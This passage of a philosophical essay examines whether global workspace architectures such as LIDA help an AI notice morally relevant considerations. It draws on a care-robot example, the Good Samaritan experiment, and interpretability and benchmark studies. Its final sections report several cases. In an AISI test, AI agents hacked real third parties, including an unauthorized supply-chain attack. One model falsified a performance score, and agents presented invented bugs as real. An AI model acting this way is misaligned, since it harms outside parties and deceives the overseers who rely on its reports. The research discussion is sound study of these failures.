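2. Moral decisions use the same mechanisms as other decisions, as Wallach and colleagues argue.
3. So a global workspace enables an agent to find morally relevant information in time to use it.

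Wallach and colleagues qualify the second premise by allowing that some moral decisions may need additional mechanisms. The word "relevant" is also ambiguous, since it can mean relevant to the robot's goal or morally relevant. Suppose the robot's only goal is to deliver medicines on time. A workspace could help it find information relevant to that goal, such as a blocked corridor. The family's grief is morally relevant even if it has no bearing on the delivery. A workspace that served the robot's goal perfectly could therefore leave the grief out of every broadcast, unless the designers or the robot's experience had also given it some weight in the bids.

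## Considerations nobody foresaw, and considerations that lose the competition

A robot controlled by LIDA can overlook the family's grief in two ways. It may have no codelet that detects grief, or a codelet may detect the grief but lose the competition for broadcast. Adding codelets helps with the first failure but can make the second more likely, because each new codelet also competes for broadcast.

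### Three meanings of "unforeseen"

Wallach and colleagues wrote in 2011 that nobody needs to specify in advance which considerations bear on a situation. Whether that is true depends on what the designers failed to foresee. Suppose a home-care robot looks after Ruth, who is 82 and lives alone. It records her sleep so that a nurse can spot early signs of illness. One afternoon, while Ruth naps, her son asks the robot for last month's records.

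The designers may have foreseen a morally relevant feature but not where it would come up. They built a codelet for confidential medical information with a clinic's prescriptions and test results in mind, and didn't imagine a son in a living room asking about sleep. The codelet can still work there, because it searches whatever is in the robot's model of the situation and only needs a link between the sleep records and the node for medical information. If the engineers filed the records with the robot's battery logs, as data from a device, that link may be missing, and then the codelet will find nothing.

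In a harder version, every feature is familiar but the combination is new. Ruth's son is worried about her, which is a reason to tell him how she sleeps. Last week he said on the phone that she should sell her house and move to a care home, and she refused. The records show that she was up at three in the morning on eleven nights. Together, these facts suggest that he could use the records as evidence that she can't live alone. There are far too many such combinations for the robot's designers to build a codelet for each one.

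A workspace might handle this the same way as the bomb on the wagon. The son's request wins a broadcast and brings back the memory of the phone call, a structure-building codelet connects the two, and an objector brings the result to attention. But some process has to get from a record of bad nights to a dispute about where Ruth should live. Without it, the robot could have all the facts in its model and draw no conclusion from them.

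*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* gives an example of how easily such a step can be missing, even when the moral rule is trivial. A robot's only rule is not to knock over any tower of drink cans that doesn't belong to its operator, who owns every tower except the red one. The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower. But when the operator steers it to face that tower and tells it to go straight, it drives through the cans, because nobody gave it the rule that driving forward knocks over whatever is in front. Adding that rule wouldn't cover other cases, such as a neighbouring tower that would topple onto the red one.

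The operator can also lie. An improved version of the robot relies on its own sensors when the operator says that the red tower is green, but it accepts the operator's false claim that the owner has given the tower away. Ruth's son could also falsely claim that his mother had agreed. A stricter version stops accepting claims from anyone who gives a forbidden order, which makes it useless to people who honestly forgot which tower was whose. To tell these people from liars, the robot would need a theory of mind, which LIDA still lacked in 2010.

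The hardest case is a kind of consideration that the robot can't represent. Suppose the designers took privacy to mean secrecy, so their codelet looks for facts that the resident has kept from the person asking. Ruth's son already knows that she sleeps badly, because she tells him every Sunday, so the records contain nothing secret and the codelet doesn't respond. But a minute-by-minute log would let him check everything she says about her nights, and her family would no longer simply take her word. No codelet can look for this consideration if the robot has no node for being taken at one's word.

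The 2011 claim holds for the request in the living room, and it could hold for the dispute about the house if the robot had enough general knowledge. The system would have to learn what to look for before it could notice the matter of Ruth's standing with her family. Wallach and colleagues were probably not claiming this much, since they accepted that someone would have to design the moral codelets.

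LIDA had designs for three kinds of learning, which covered recognizing things, remembering events and improving actions. In 2010, Wallach and colleagues described a fourth kind, learning what to attend to, as "contemplated but not yet designed", but later in the same article they listed it among the four modes of learning that made LIDA unique. They believed AI researchers had completely ignored this fourth kind, because few AI systems had mechanisms for both attention and learning.

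### Whether novelty could fill the gap

A defender of LIDA can reply that an agent doesn't need a codelet for every new kind of consideration if an unfamiliar situation makes it stop and think. A situation that fits no learned response takes LIDA more than one cycle, and Wallach and colleagues expect proposals and objections to come to mind as the agent attends to it. The son's request could remind the robot of the afternoon when Ruth caught him checking the dates on the food in her fridge and told him that she wasn't a child. An objector could use that memory as a reason not to show him the records, even though nobody had defined what the two cases have in common. If similar objections came up often, the robot could form a new node for them. People probably learn many moral concepts this way, long after they first hear the complaints.

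LIDA also has a safeguard against thoughtless habits, since it can learn to perform an action within a single cycle only if it has chosen that action at least once by deliberating. The robot therefore couldn't get into the habit of showing people Ruth's records without ever having considered whether it should.

However, deliberation starts only if the situation seems new to the agent, and the son's request may not seem new. The robot shows the same records to the nurse every Monday. It deliberated about this once, found no objection, and now does it out of habit. If the template it learned applies to anyone involved in Ruth's care, the son fits it too, and the robot will show him the records within one cycle. His request is new because he differs morally from the nurse, and a robot that can't detect this difference has no reason to pause.

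Memory may not help either, because a request for the records is more like the nurse's visits than like the quarrel about the fridge. Learning a new node also requires some test of whether it is worth keeping. LIDA creates new representations freely in every cycle and lets them decay unless later cycles reinforce them. Ruth's complaints could reinforce a node for being taken at one's word, but she slept through the conversation, so she can't complain about it.

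In this case, a designer could avoid the problem with a simple rule that the robot must ask Ruth before showing anyone her records. The rule protects her in all three versions, though the robot notices nothing. Machines can behave well in this way. Wallach and Allen credit even an autopilot with some "functional morality", despite its low sensitivity to ethical values. In the computer ethicist James Moor's terms, the autopilot is an implicit ethical agent, meaning that its behaviour conforms to moral standards although it doesn't reason about them.

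But the designer first had to see that sleep records need such a rule and weather reports don't. A robot that asked permission for everything would be as useless as the suspicious robot among the cans. The rule also fails if Ruth is unconscious and an ambulance crew needs to know how she has been sleeping.

### Strength of feeling and moral importance

Even a complete set of codelets wouldn't be enough if the wrong coalition kept winning. In LIDA, feelings strongly influence which coalition wins, and the strength of a feeling is a poor measure of moral importance. Suppose Ruth's son is crying. The coalition for his distress has a total activation of 0.70, with 0.40 from a feeling of alarm and 0.30 from its codelets. Ruth is asleep in the next room, so her face and voice can't trigger a strong feeling on her behalf. The coalition for her privacy has a total of 0.50, with only 0.05 from a faint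 unease and 0.45 from its codelets.

His distress wins. It matters morally, but his tears don't make it more important than her privacy. Absent people, harms far in the future and betrayals that nobody will discover are at the same disadvantage in this competition.

Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that a LIDA agent, like a person, may act on strong impulses without considering what others need, which is one reason they call the model morally neutral. They want principles and reflection to strengthen the agent's good tendencies and weaken its bad ones. But a rule in LIDA can count against an action only after winning the same competition for broadcast that the impulse goes through.

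Learning could make the imbalance worse. LIDA learns from what it broadcasts, and memories linked to strong feelings grow stronger each time they come to attention. Suppose the robot has come to feel threatened by visitors with foreign accents. That feeling wins attention whenever such a visitor arrives, which reinforces it. The last ten of these visitors were harmless, but that fact has no strong feeling attached, so it rarely wins attention and the robot learns little from it.

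The codelet that compares expected with actual results could break this pattern. If the robot expected trouble and the visitor only drank a cup of tea, the difference would compete strongly for attention. But a robot that turned such visitors away at the door would never find out that it was wrong. The robot would not necessarily learn more from a more intense feeling, since Wallach and colleagues say that strong feelings interfere with learning beyond a certain point.

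In a later review, *Artificial consciousness*, Chella (2023) views the design more favourably, describing it as a set of unconscious processors that analyse a problem from different perspectives, such as duties, consequences and past experience. The processor that prevails generates the action. Chella considers this more versatile than the roboticist Ronald Arkin's approach, in which a machine checks each action against fixed rules such as the Geneva Convention.

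A system that can take several perspectives is more flexible, but on this description a perspective that loses narrowly has no more influence on the action than one that loses badly. In LIDA itself, however, an objection that loses the competition for one broadcast may win a later one if the agent has not yet acted.

### How long an objection has

Time therefore matters. Suppose an objection has the same chance, p, of winning each broadcast, whatever happened in the others, and the agent acts after k broadcasts unless the objection comes up. The chance that it never comes up is

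(1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance of winning each broadcast | Never comes up in 5 broadcasts | In 20 broadcasts | In 100 broadcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 0.08% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Five broadcasts take between half a second and a second at the rate LIDA's designers assume for people. A computer could run the cycles much faster, and Wallach and colleagues suggest that a future agent might consider a broader range of proposals and objections than a person can. The extra cycles would help an objection that seldom wins, but not one that always loses, as Ruth's privacy would if her son kept crying and the two totals stayed at 0.70 and 0.50.

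A deadline makes an agent more likely to miss a weak objection in two ways. In LIDA, a codelet that tracks the deadline gains activation as the deadline approaches and shortens the timer with every cycle. The agent gets fewer broadcasts, and thoughts about the deadline take up more of them. If the number of broadcasts (k) falls from 20 to 5 while the objection's chance of winning each one (p) falls from 10% to 2%, the chance of missing the objection rises from 12% to 90%.

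### The Good Samaritan experiment

Hurry has a similar effect on people. *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) reports an experiment based on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials pass a man whom robbers have left half dead, and a religious outcast stops to help him. Darley and Batson analysed the behaviour of 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk, either about the parable or about careers for seminary graduates, and then walked to the next building to record it. An assistant told some students that they were already late, others to go right over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare.

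On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. He was part of the experiment. Of the students with time to spare, 63% (5 of 8) offered some kind of help, compared with 45% (10 of 22) of those told to go right over and 10% (1 of 10) of those who were late. Measures of how and why the students were religious did not predict who would help.

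The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference. Of the students who were going to speak about the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. Each group had only about 20 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and it doesn't show that thinking about the parable is useless. But thinking about it plainly wasn't enough for everyone, because several students stepped right over the man on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan.

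Darley and Batson scored each response from 0 to 5. Students who didn't notice that the man might need help scored 0, and those who noticed but did nothing scored 1, so the scale separates a failure to notice from a failure to act. The ten late students averaged 0.7, or 7 points in total. The one who helped scored at least 2, which leaves at most 5 points for the other nine. Each of those nine scored 0 or 1, so at least four scored 0.

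The interviews afterwards also suggest two kinds of failure. Almost all the hurried students said that the man had possibly needed help. Some said they had not seen the scene as calling for an ethical decision as they walked past. Others arrived anxious and seemed to have decided not to stop. Darley and Batson point out that the experimenter was depending on these students to be on time, so they may have been torn between helping two people, not simply callous. In a workspace, the first kind of failure would correspond to a need that was never broadcast as a moral matter, and the second to a need that was broadcast as one but then lost to the promise to hurry.

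These results make it harder to argue for a workspace from the brain's success. Shanahan and Baars start from the fact that people find relevant information, and look for an architecture that could explain how. People do this less reliably in moral matters, and a machine that copied the human mind faithfully might walk past the man too. Still, the hurried students could recognize his need once they had time to reflect, and most of those who were not in a hurry stopped. The experiment suggests that people have the ability but that pressure easily stops them from using it. Wallach and colleagues cited the result in 2011 among studies showing that small changes in a situation can alter moral behaviour.

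Some of the students who stopped made a different mistake. The man told them that he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest, but they would not leave him. They wanted to take him for coffee or tell him about the strength they found in Christ, while he grew more and more worried that the next student would arrive. They had quickly settled on an interpretation of what he needed, and nothing he said changed it. Darley and Batson first called this help rigid, but then allowed that it might only be different. A care robot could likewise keep offering Ruth company after she had asked to be left alone, if the idea that she was lonely kept winning the competition.

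People often blame someone for failing to notice something, but some work on machine responsibility concentrates on what the machine did attend to. Chella describes a simulation by Paul Bello and Will Bridewell in which ARCADIA, a program whose design borrows from global workspace theory, drives a car that hits a pedestrian. In one scenario, ARCADIA is attending to the middle of the road when the pedestrian enters from the left. In the other, it attends to the pedestrian and steers towards them. Bello and Bridewell conclude that ARCADIA caused only the second collision voluntarily. That is a reasonable account of intention, but a driver who never looks to the left is also at fault, and so are the designers of a care robot if Ruth's privacy can never win its attention.

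### Self-interest and sentience

Most critics whose arguments bear on LIDA's moral codelets were writing about something else. Rivers and Hankins question whether a workspace can find what is relevant, but don't discuss ethics. The robot among the cans illustrates a problem for machine ethics in general. Beavers (2011), in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, describes a "moral frame problem" for attempts to implement Kantian and utilitarian theories. Beavers sees the move towards hybrid designs, a class that includes LIDA, as a response to such failures. Applying any of these arguments to moral codelets goes beyond what the critics wrote. The computer scientist Drew McDermott and the philosopher Steve Torrance were also writing about artificial agents in general, but Wallach and colleagues discuss their objections in the articles on LIDA.

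In *What Matters to a Machine?*, McDermott (2011) argues that ethical behaviour is extremely hard to automate because it requires "solving all of AI", and that even this might not be enough. The requirement fits the case of Ruth's records well, since the robot needs a good grasp of families, illness and houses to see what is at stake. McDermott's reason for doubting that solving all of AI would be enough concerns temptation.

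Anderson and Anderson (2011) explain, in their *Introduction* to part of a collection on machine ethics, that McDermott models an ethical dilemma as a situation in which someone knows what is right but self-interest inclines them to do something else. McDermott attributes such dilemmas to the peculiar architecture of the human brain, which would be virtually impossible to automate. On this view, a machine that was never tempted to put its own interests ahead of the needs of others could act neither morally nor immorally.

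Anderson and Anderson reply on behalf of critics that few ethicists would accept this definition. A dilemma is more often a case where someone doesn't know which action is right.

LIDA can at least represent something like temptation. In the Photoshop example, the urge to copy the program competes with the rule against stealing. McDermott could answer that a number representing an urge doesn't give the agent anything to gain or lose. Either way, temptation doesn't explain the robot's mistake when it shows Ruth's records to her son. It gains nothing by showing them, and a robot with no interests could make the same mistake.

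Torrance's objection comes closer to the problem of noticing, because it concerns the recognition of suffering. As Wallach and colleagues report it, Torrance holds that only biological organisms can be genuinely sentient, and that an agent unable to feel pleasure and pain lacks the "empathic rationality" that moral agency requires. They accept that an agent without empathy may fail at some kinds of moral challenge, but deny that every moral challenge requires it. They concede that, if Torrance is right, silicon-based agents will never get beyond "a kind of deductive empathy", in which they work out what someone feels without sharing the feeling. According to a review in Philosophy Now, Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* emphasises behaviour that is functionally equivalent to a moral agent's. For Ruth, deductive empathy might be enough, since the robot could infer that she would feel humiliated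 if her son checked her account of each night against a log. But it would need the knowledge to make that inference before he saw the records, and the inference would have to win the competition for broadcast while he stood there in tears.

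## What working AI systems show

The medicine robot and Ruth's care robot are imaginary, so they can illustrate what a workspace might do. Only working systems can show whether a workspace makes a system sensitive to what is relevant, and whether a system can have that sensitivity without one.

### Workspaces that people built

IDA, the program from which LIDA developed, helped the Navy assign sailors to new postings. When a sailor's posting was ending, IDA discussed the next one with the sailor by e-mail, searched the Navy's records for vacancies and offered some of them, balancing the sailor's wishes against the Navy's needs and regulations. Its designers knew how Navy staff made these decisions and built the relevant considerations into the program, so IDA never had to discover that a new kind of reason mattered. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, describe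 IDA and similar early programs as generally very simple, and say that extending their abilities would require significant changes to their architecture.

Shanahan's simulated robot from 2006 shows more clearly what a workspace can contribute. The robot's world contained only three coloured cylinders, and its camera could see just the one in front. In the run Shanahan describes, the robot faces the green cylinder. One group of artificial neurons produces a signal to turn right, and another produces a signal to turn left. The signal to turn right is stronger, so a purely reactive robot would turn right at once.

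In this robot, a veto holds back the action while the workspace broadcasts the image of the green cylinder. An association area responds with the expected result of turning right, a view of the red cylinder. This activates "punish" neurons, which lower the bid for turning right. The expected result of turning left is a view of the blue cylinder, which activates "reward" neurons. After about 17 seconds, the robot turns left.

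Broadcast and rehearsal changed the robot's choice, but Shanahan's training script had already set the recommended actions, their expected results, and the values of red and blue. Shanahan also notes that the workspace supported only deliberation and did not have to assemble a response to a novel situation, which is the harder task for a theory of relevance.

In 2015 Tamas Madl and Franklin outlined how a LIDA-based care robot could make moral decisions in a restricted domain. The restriction makes the task more manageable, but largely because designers can list most of what matters in a small domain.

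In 2021, Anirudh Goyal and colleagues replaced hand-written specialists with trained ones. In their neural networks, modules compete to write to a small shared memory, or workspace, whose contents then go to all of them. One task was to tell whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle, which requires combining information from distant parts of an image. Networks with the workspace did better than standard ones, in which every part can exchange information directly with every other. Training determined which modules wrote to the workspace, so nobody had to set the bids by hand, but the researchers still chose the tasks and supplied the correct answers.

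### Testing whether the broadcast matters

Better performance doesn't show what a workspace contributed. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, devised a more direct test. They built a small language model in which one module reads records of who holds each object and another reads records of where each person is. The model needs both sets of records to answer "Where is the football?" The first module can broadcast the holder's name so that the second can look up where that person is. He and Wu call this recombination, and it is what global workspace theory describes.

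In a different design, the first module might also have access to the locations. It could then work out the whole answer, and the second module would only pass it on. He and Wu call this relay. Both arrangements give correct answers, and both fail when the researchers cut the connection, so neither test can distinguish them.

He and Wu therefore swap a message between two stories. In the first, Jeff is holding the football in the room and Bill is at the hospital. In the second, Bill has it in the kitchen. They run the model on the first story but insert the first module's message from the second. There are three possible results:

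- "Room" means that the message had no effect.
- "Kitchen" means that the message carried a finished answer.
- "Hospital" means that the message carried Bill's name and the second module looked him up in its own records.

In their four main models, the swap produced the "hospital" kind of answer in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without it. He and Wu then left the inserted message in place but restored the second module's original memory queries. This cancelled the swap's effect in all but one case, so the message worked by changing what the second module retrieved.

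A broadcast led a specialist module to retrieve a record it would not otherwise have used, which is strong evidence that the process Shanahan and Baars rely on can work. However, the model's world contained only four objects, four people and four places. The type of question determined which module would answer, and the researchers had divided the records so that each module needed the other.

Other models He and Wu tested show that a workspace doesn't guarantee this result. In one model, a single module read all the records, and the broadcast had almost no effect on the answers. Two other models differed only in their training data, yet one relayed answers and the other recombined information. So whether a broadcast helps a system find relevant information depends on the workspace, what the system has learned, and what each module can access.

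### Workspaces around language models

A language agent is a program that connects a language model to other components, such as a memory, a planner and software tools. Several recent designs add a workspace. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) uses competition and broadcast to monitor the health of an agent's tools, and treats this as an engineering pattern, not a model of the mind. It also mentions CogniPair, a 2025 system that uses a workspace to simulate speed dating and job matching.

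*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to prefer a workspace to an ordinary shared memory. Agents that share a passive memory have to keep checking it to decide what to do next, and nothing in it prompts them to start or interrupt a task. A workspace broadcasts information to the agents, so they don't have to check for it. Shanahan and Baars made a similar point about a central process that has to find the right question to ask.

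| System | What it selects | Who set the options |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | Vacant posts to offer a sailor | Its designers, following Navy practice |
| Shanahan's robot | A turn to the left or right | A training script |
| The networks of Goyal and colleagues | Which modules write to the shared memory | Training, on tasks the researchers chose |
| He and Wu's main models | Which record to retrieve, given a broadcast | Training, within a very small world |
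| The tool-routing agent | Which signal about its tools to broadcast | Its designers, who chose what to monitor |
| CogniPair | Behaviour in simulated dating and hiring | Its designers, who chose the social settings |

A workspace made of language models is hard to evaluate because each model may already be good at finding relevant information. If such an agent noticed the grieving family, it might be because of the models' own abilities and not the competition between them. A fair test would compare the agent with the same models connected in a simpler way. He and Wu's swap could then help show what the messages contributed, since they propose their method for any system whose modules or agents pass messages.

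Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that existing language agents come close to having a workspace, even when nobody designed them around global workspace theory, and that simple changes would complete it. They look for uptake (the entry of information into the workspace), processing (combining it there) and broadcast. They conclude that, if the theory is correct, language agents might easily be made conscious, if they aren't already. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious, describing the presence of a workspace in a bare language model as "debated" and an agent with a shared memory as closer to having one.

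Even if Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, an agent could meet their conditions and still miss the right information. For example, the robot that broadcast the colour of the walls while it pulled out the bomb had uptake, processing and broadcast.

### What language models learn

Engineers make a language model by training a large neural network to predict the next token in a text (usually a word or part of one), and then training it further as an assistant. They don't give it a list of specialists, but the model can connect information from very different domains. If someone asks why a pharmacy might run out of a drug next week, it can suggest a strike at a foreign port.

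One explanation is that AI systems pick out what is relevant mainly because of learning, and that broadcast contributes little. People mostly write things that bear on what they have just written, so a network that learns to continue their texts also learns much of what they treat as relevant, as a child learns what matters from parents and teachers. The network can also learn people's mistakes, because the texts record what they treated as relevant, whether or not they were right.

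The network also has a fast way to apply what it has learned, called attention, which compares the current position in a text with every earlier one and draws most heavily on the best matches. In a text of 100,000 tokens, a single attention unit can make about 100,000 comparisons for the next token. So the model does examine everything in front of it, but each comparison is simple, as in the first stage of MAC/FAC, and modern hardware can make them in parallel. The model's general knowledge is spread across the strengths of its connections, which fits poorly with Fodor's picture of a search through a list of beliefs.

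A rival explanation is that training produced something like a workspace inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for one in Anthropic's Claude models. A language model processes text through a series of layers. The researchers wanted to find the patterns in its middle layers that would, on average, make it more likely to say a particular word now or later. Leaving out a rescaling step, their method gives every word a score:

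scores = W Jₗ hₗ.

Here hₗ is the model's internal state at layer l. The matrix Jₗ gives the effect of a small change in that state on the model's final state, averaged over a thousand texts. W converts a final state into a score for each word. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, and they call the set of patterns it finds the J-space.

The J-space typically holds about 25 active patterns at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity. Its contents affect the model's reasoning. When the model completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the J-space, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. If the researchers replace it with "ant", the model answers six instead of eight. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary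 of the research, replacing "France" with "China" changes the model's answers about the capital, the language, the continent and the currency. Many different processes can therefore use the same piece of information, much as if it were broadcast to them.

There are also signs of competition. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by an artificial blend of two country names. In the early layers, the model's state varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about a third of the way through the network, it switched sharply to one country or the other.

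### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the model needs the J-space for by suppressing the J-space's ten strongest patterns across a band of layers and giving the model fourteen tasks. The model still recognized a text's sentiment, picked the odd one out and found answers to questions in a passage almost as well as before. But it did much worse at completing analogies, summarizing and translating, scoring well below a smaller, unaltered model. In a separate test of multi-step reasoning, the heaviest suppression reduced the model's accuracy to near zero.

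With much of its J-space suppressed, the model could still find an answer in a passage, which requires picking out the relevant words from many irrelevant ones. So a system can have some sensitivity to relevance without this kind of workspace. Analogy, which Fodor thought the purest case of unencapsulated thought, did depend on the J-space. This supports Shanahan and Baars, though completing an analogy differs from remembering a distant case, such as the general's story, when nobody has mentioned it.

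In an experiment Anthropic describes, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Both tasks used information about the passage's language, but only naming an author, the less practised task, relied on the J-space for it.

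Opinions differ on how closely the J-space resembles a global workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache find "several points of close similarity" to the human one. Gurnee and colleagues themselves point out that the model has no clearly separate specialists, and that it shares information in a single pass through its layers, not in loops as the brain does. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the method favours patterns whose effects grow in a consistent way as they pass through the network. They think this explains the earlier results, but take no position on whether such patterns form a workspace.

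Gurnee and colleagues can read what information enters the J-space, but they don't know what causes it to enter. This is the biggest gap for an account of relevance, which most needs to explain why some information wins the competition to enter.

One comparison suggests that training provides part of the ability to notice what matters. A user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a medicine, apparently without realizing the danger. In the finished assistant, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear in the J-space while the model is still reading the message. In the same model before assistant training, they appear only when it begins to write a reply. The training made them appear earlier without changing the architecture. The two explanations are compatible, since learning could determine how strongly information competes to enter the workspace, and the workspace could distribute what gets in.

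### Finding moral features among irrelevant details

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tested language models on a written version of the frame problem, without giving them any worked examples. Several commercial models did consistently well. But the writer of such a task has already chosen a few facts to mention, so the task leaves out much of the difficulty that Dennett's robots faced.

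Moral tests often have the same weakness. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that test cases usually leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" or "lie" that make the moral issue obvious. They therefore ran one experiment with 12 cases from earlier research and, for comparison, a second with 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details.

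Six language models and a group of ordinary people answered the same questions about each case, including which features were morally relevant. In the second experiment, professional philosophers answered them too. Nearly 600 other people then judged each experiment by comparing answers two at a time. From these comparisons, Kilov and colleagues calculated a score β for each system, with the ordinary people's score set at zero. The chance that a system's answer beats the ordinary person's answer is

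1 / (1 + e^−β).

The table gives this chance for identifying morally relevant features, wherever the difference from 50% was statistically significant.

| Who answered | Cases from earlier research | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
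| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Philosophers | Did not take part | No clear difference |

Four models did better than the ordinary people on the familiar cases, but none did on the new ones. This fits the idea that earlier tests gave the models much of what they would otherwise have had to notice. It could also mean that the models had seen the familiar cases during training.

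The comparison with people is imperfect because, for each case, Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several human answers but used the first answer from each model. The judges may also have been responding to style as well as content. They didn't rate the philosophers above the ordinary people, so they may have been unable to recognize a more expert answer. The two sets of cases differed in more ways than the amount of irrelevant detail, so the experiments don't measure precisely how much that detail matters. They do show that performance on tidy cases is a poor guide to performance on untidy ones.

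These models are now well out of date. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 cases. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, first without distractions and then with emotional or neutral short stories, irrelevant details, or records of unrelated conversations added. If a model recognizes what matters, these distractions should not change its list much.

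To compare two lists of features, the researchers represented each feature's meaning as a vector, matched each feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other, and averaged the similarities. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Lists for the same case with and without distractions scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average. A much smaller and older model scored close to the level for unrelated cases under several kinds of distraction, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

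This is encouraging, but an average can hide the loss of one crucial feature. Suppose a model lists ten features, and nine of them reappear in the second list with a similarity of 0.88. The tenth is missing, and its closest match has a similarity of only 0.61. The average is still 0.85, near the top of the range the researchers found. If the missing feature was the family's grief, the model would get a high score despite leaving out the most important feature of the case.

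Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stable answers aren't always good ones. A model that listed harm, fairness and autonomy for every case would be perfectly stable but not at all sensitive. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the undistorted cases.

The models in both studies also have instructions to look for moral features. John, too, might have named the woman's discomfort on the crowded train if someone had asked him what mattered morally. The medicine robot has to notice what matters at the family's door without being asked, while it is trying to make a delivery.

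### Recognizing harm without avoiding it

A model can also recognize a problem without changing what it does. Gurnee and colleagues asked a Claude model to choose between pairs of goals, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low. They then started its answer for it, choosing the goal it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the model's J-space, but in 88% of cases it went on to defend the choice it had been given. When the opening instead contained a factual error, or a choice that was obviously wrong for the person the model was describing, the model went along with the mistake only 3% of the time.

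A more serious incident is harder to interpret. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a routine test of hacking skills when AI agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 attempts to hack third parties, including one to insert malicious code into an open-source project. At that time, AISI did not know how far the agents had believed they were in a fictional test.

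In October 2026, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It examines why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, pursued an unauthorized supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on).

A model that attacks a real target may have represented the target as fictional. If it didn't, it may have failed to represent the harm during the task, or it may have given the harm too little weight. The same two explanations are possible for the students who hurried past the man in the doorway. Asking the model about the attack separately can't show which explanation is correct, because the question causes the model to represent the harm. Reading the model's internal state during the attack might help.

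Such readings were also informative in a test Anthropic describes, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but falsified the score instead. As the model typed the false figures, "manipulation" was active in its J-space. The model therefore carried on even though some representation of what it was doing was available.

Gurnee and colleagues found that training can make such representations more effective. They interrupted a smaller Claude model during various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give answers based on principles from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its models. They trained it only on these reflections, not on how it carried out the tasks.

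They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In each of 27 long transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, and the model had to write a short progress report. On a scale from 0 (a full admission) to 1 (presenting the invented bug as real), the model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in its J-space. When the researchers suppressed these and related words, the score rose to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on them.

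In this test, unlike those of Kilov and colleagues, nobody asked the model what was morally relevant. A consideration came up during another task and changed what the model did, as Wallach and colleagues hoped would happen in LIDA. But that consideration was honesty, which people had already written into the principles behind the training, so the experiment did not test whether the model could notice a kind of consideration that nobody had thought to include.
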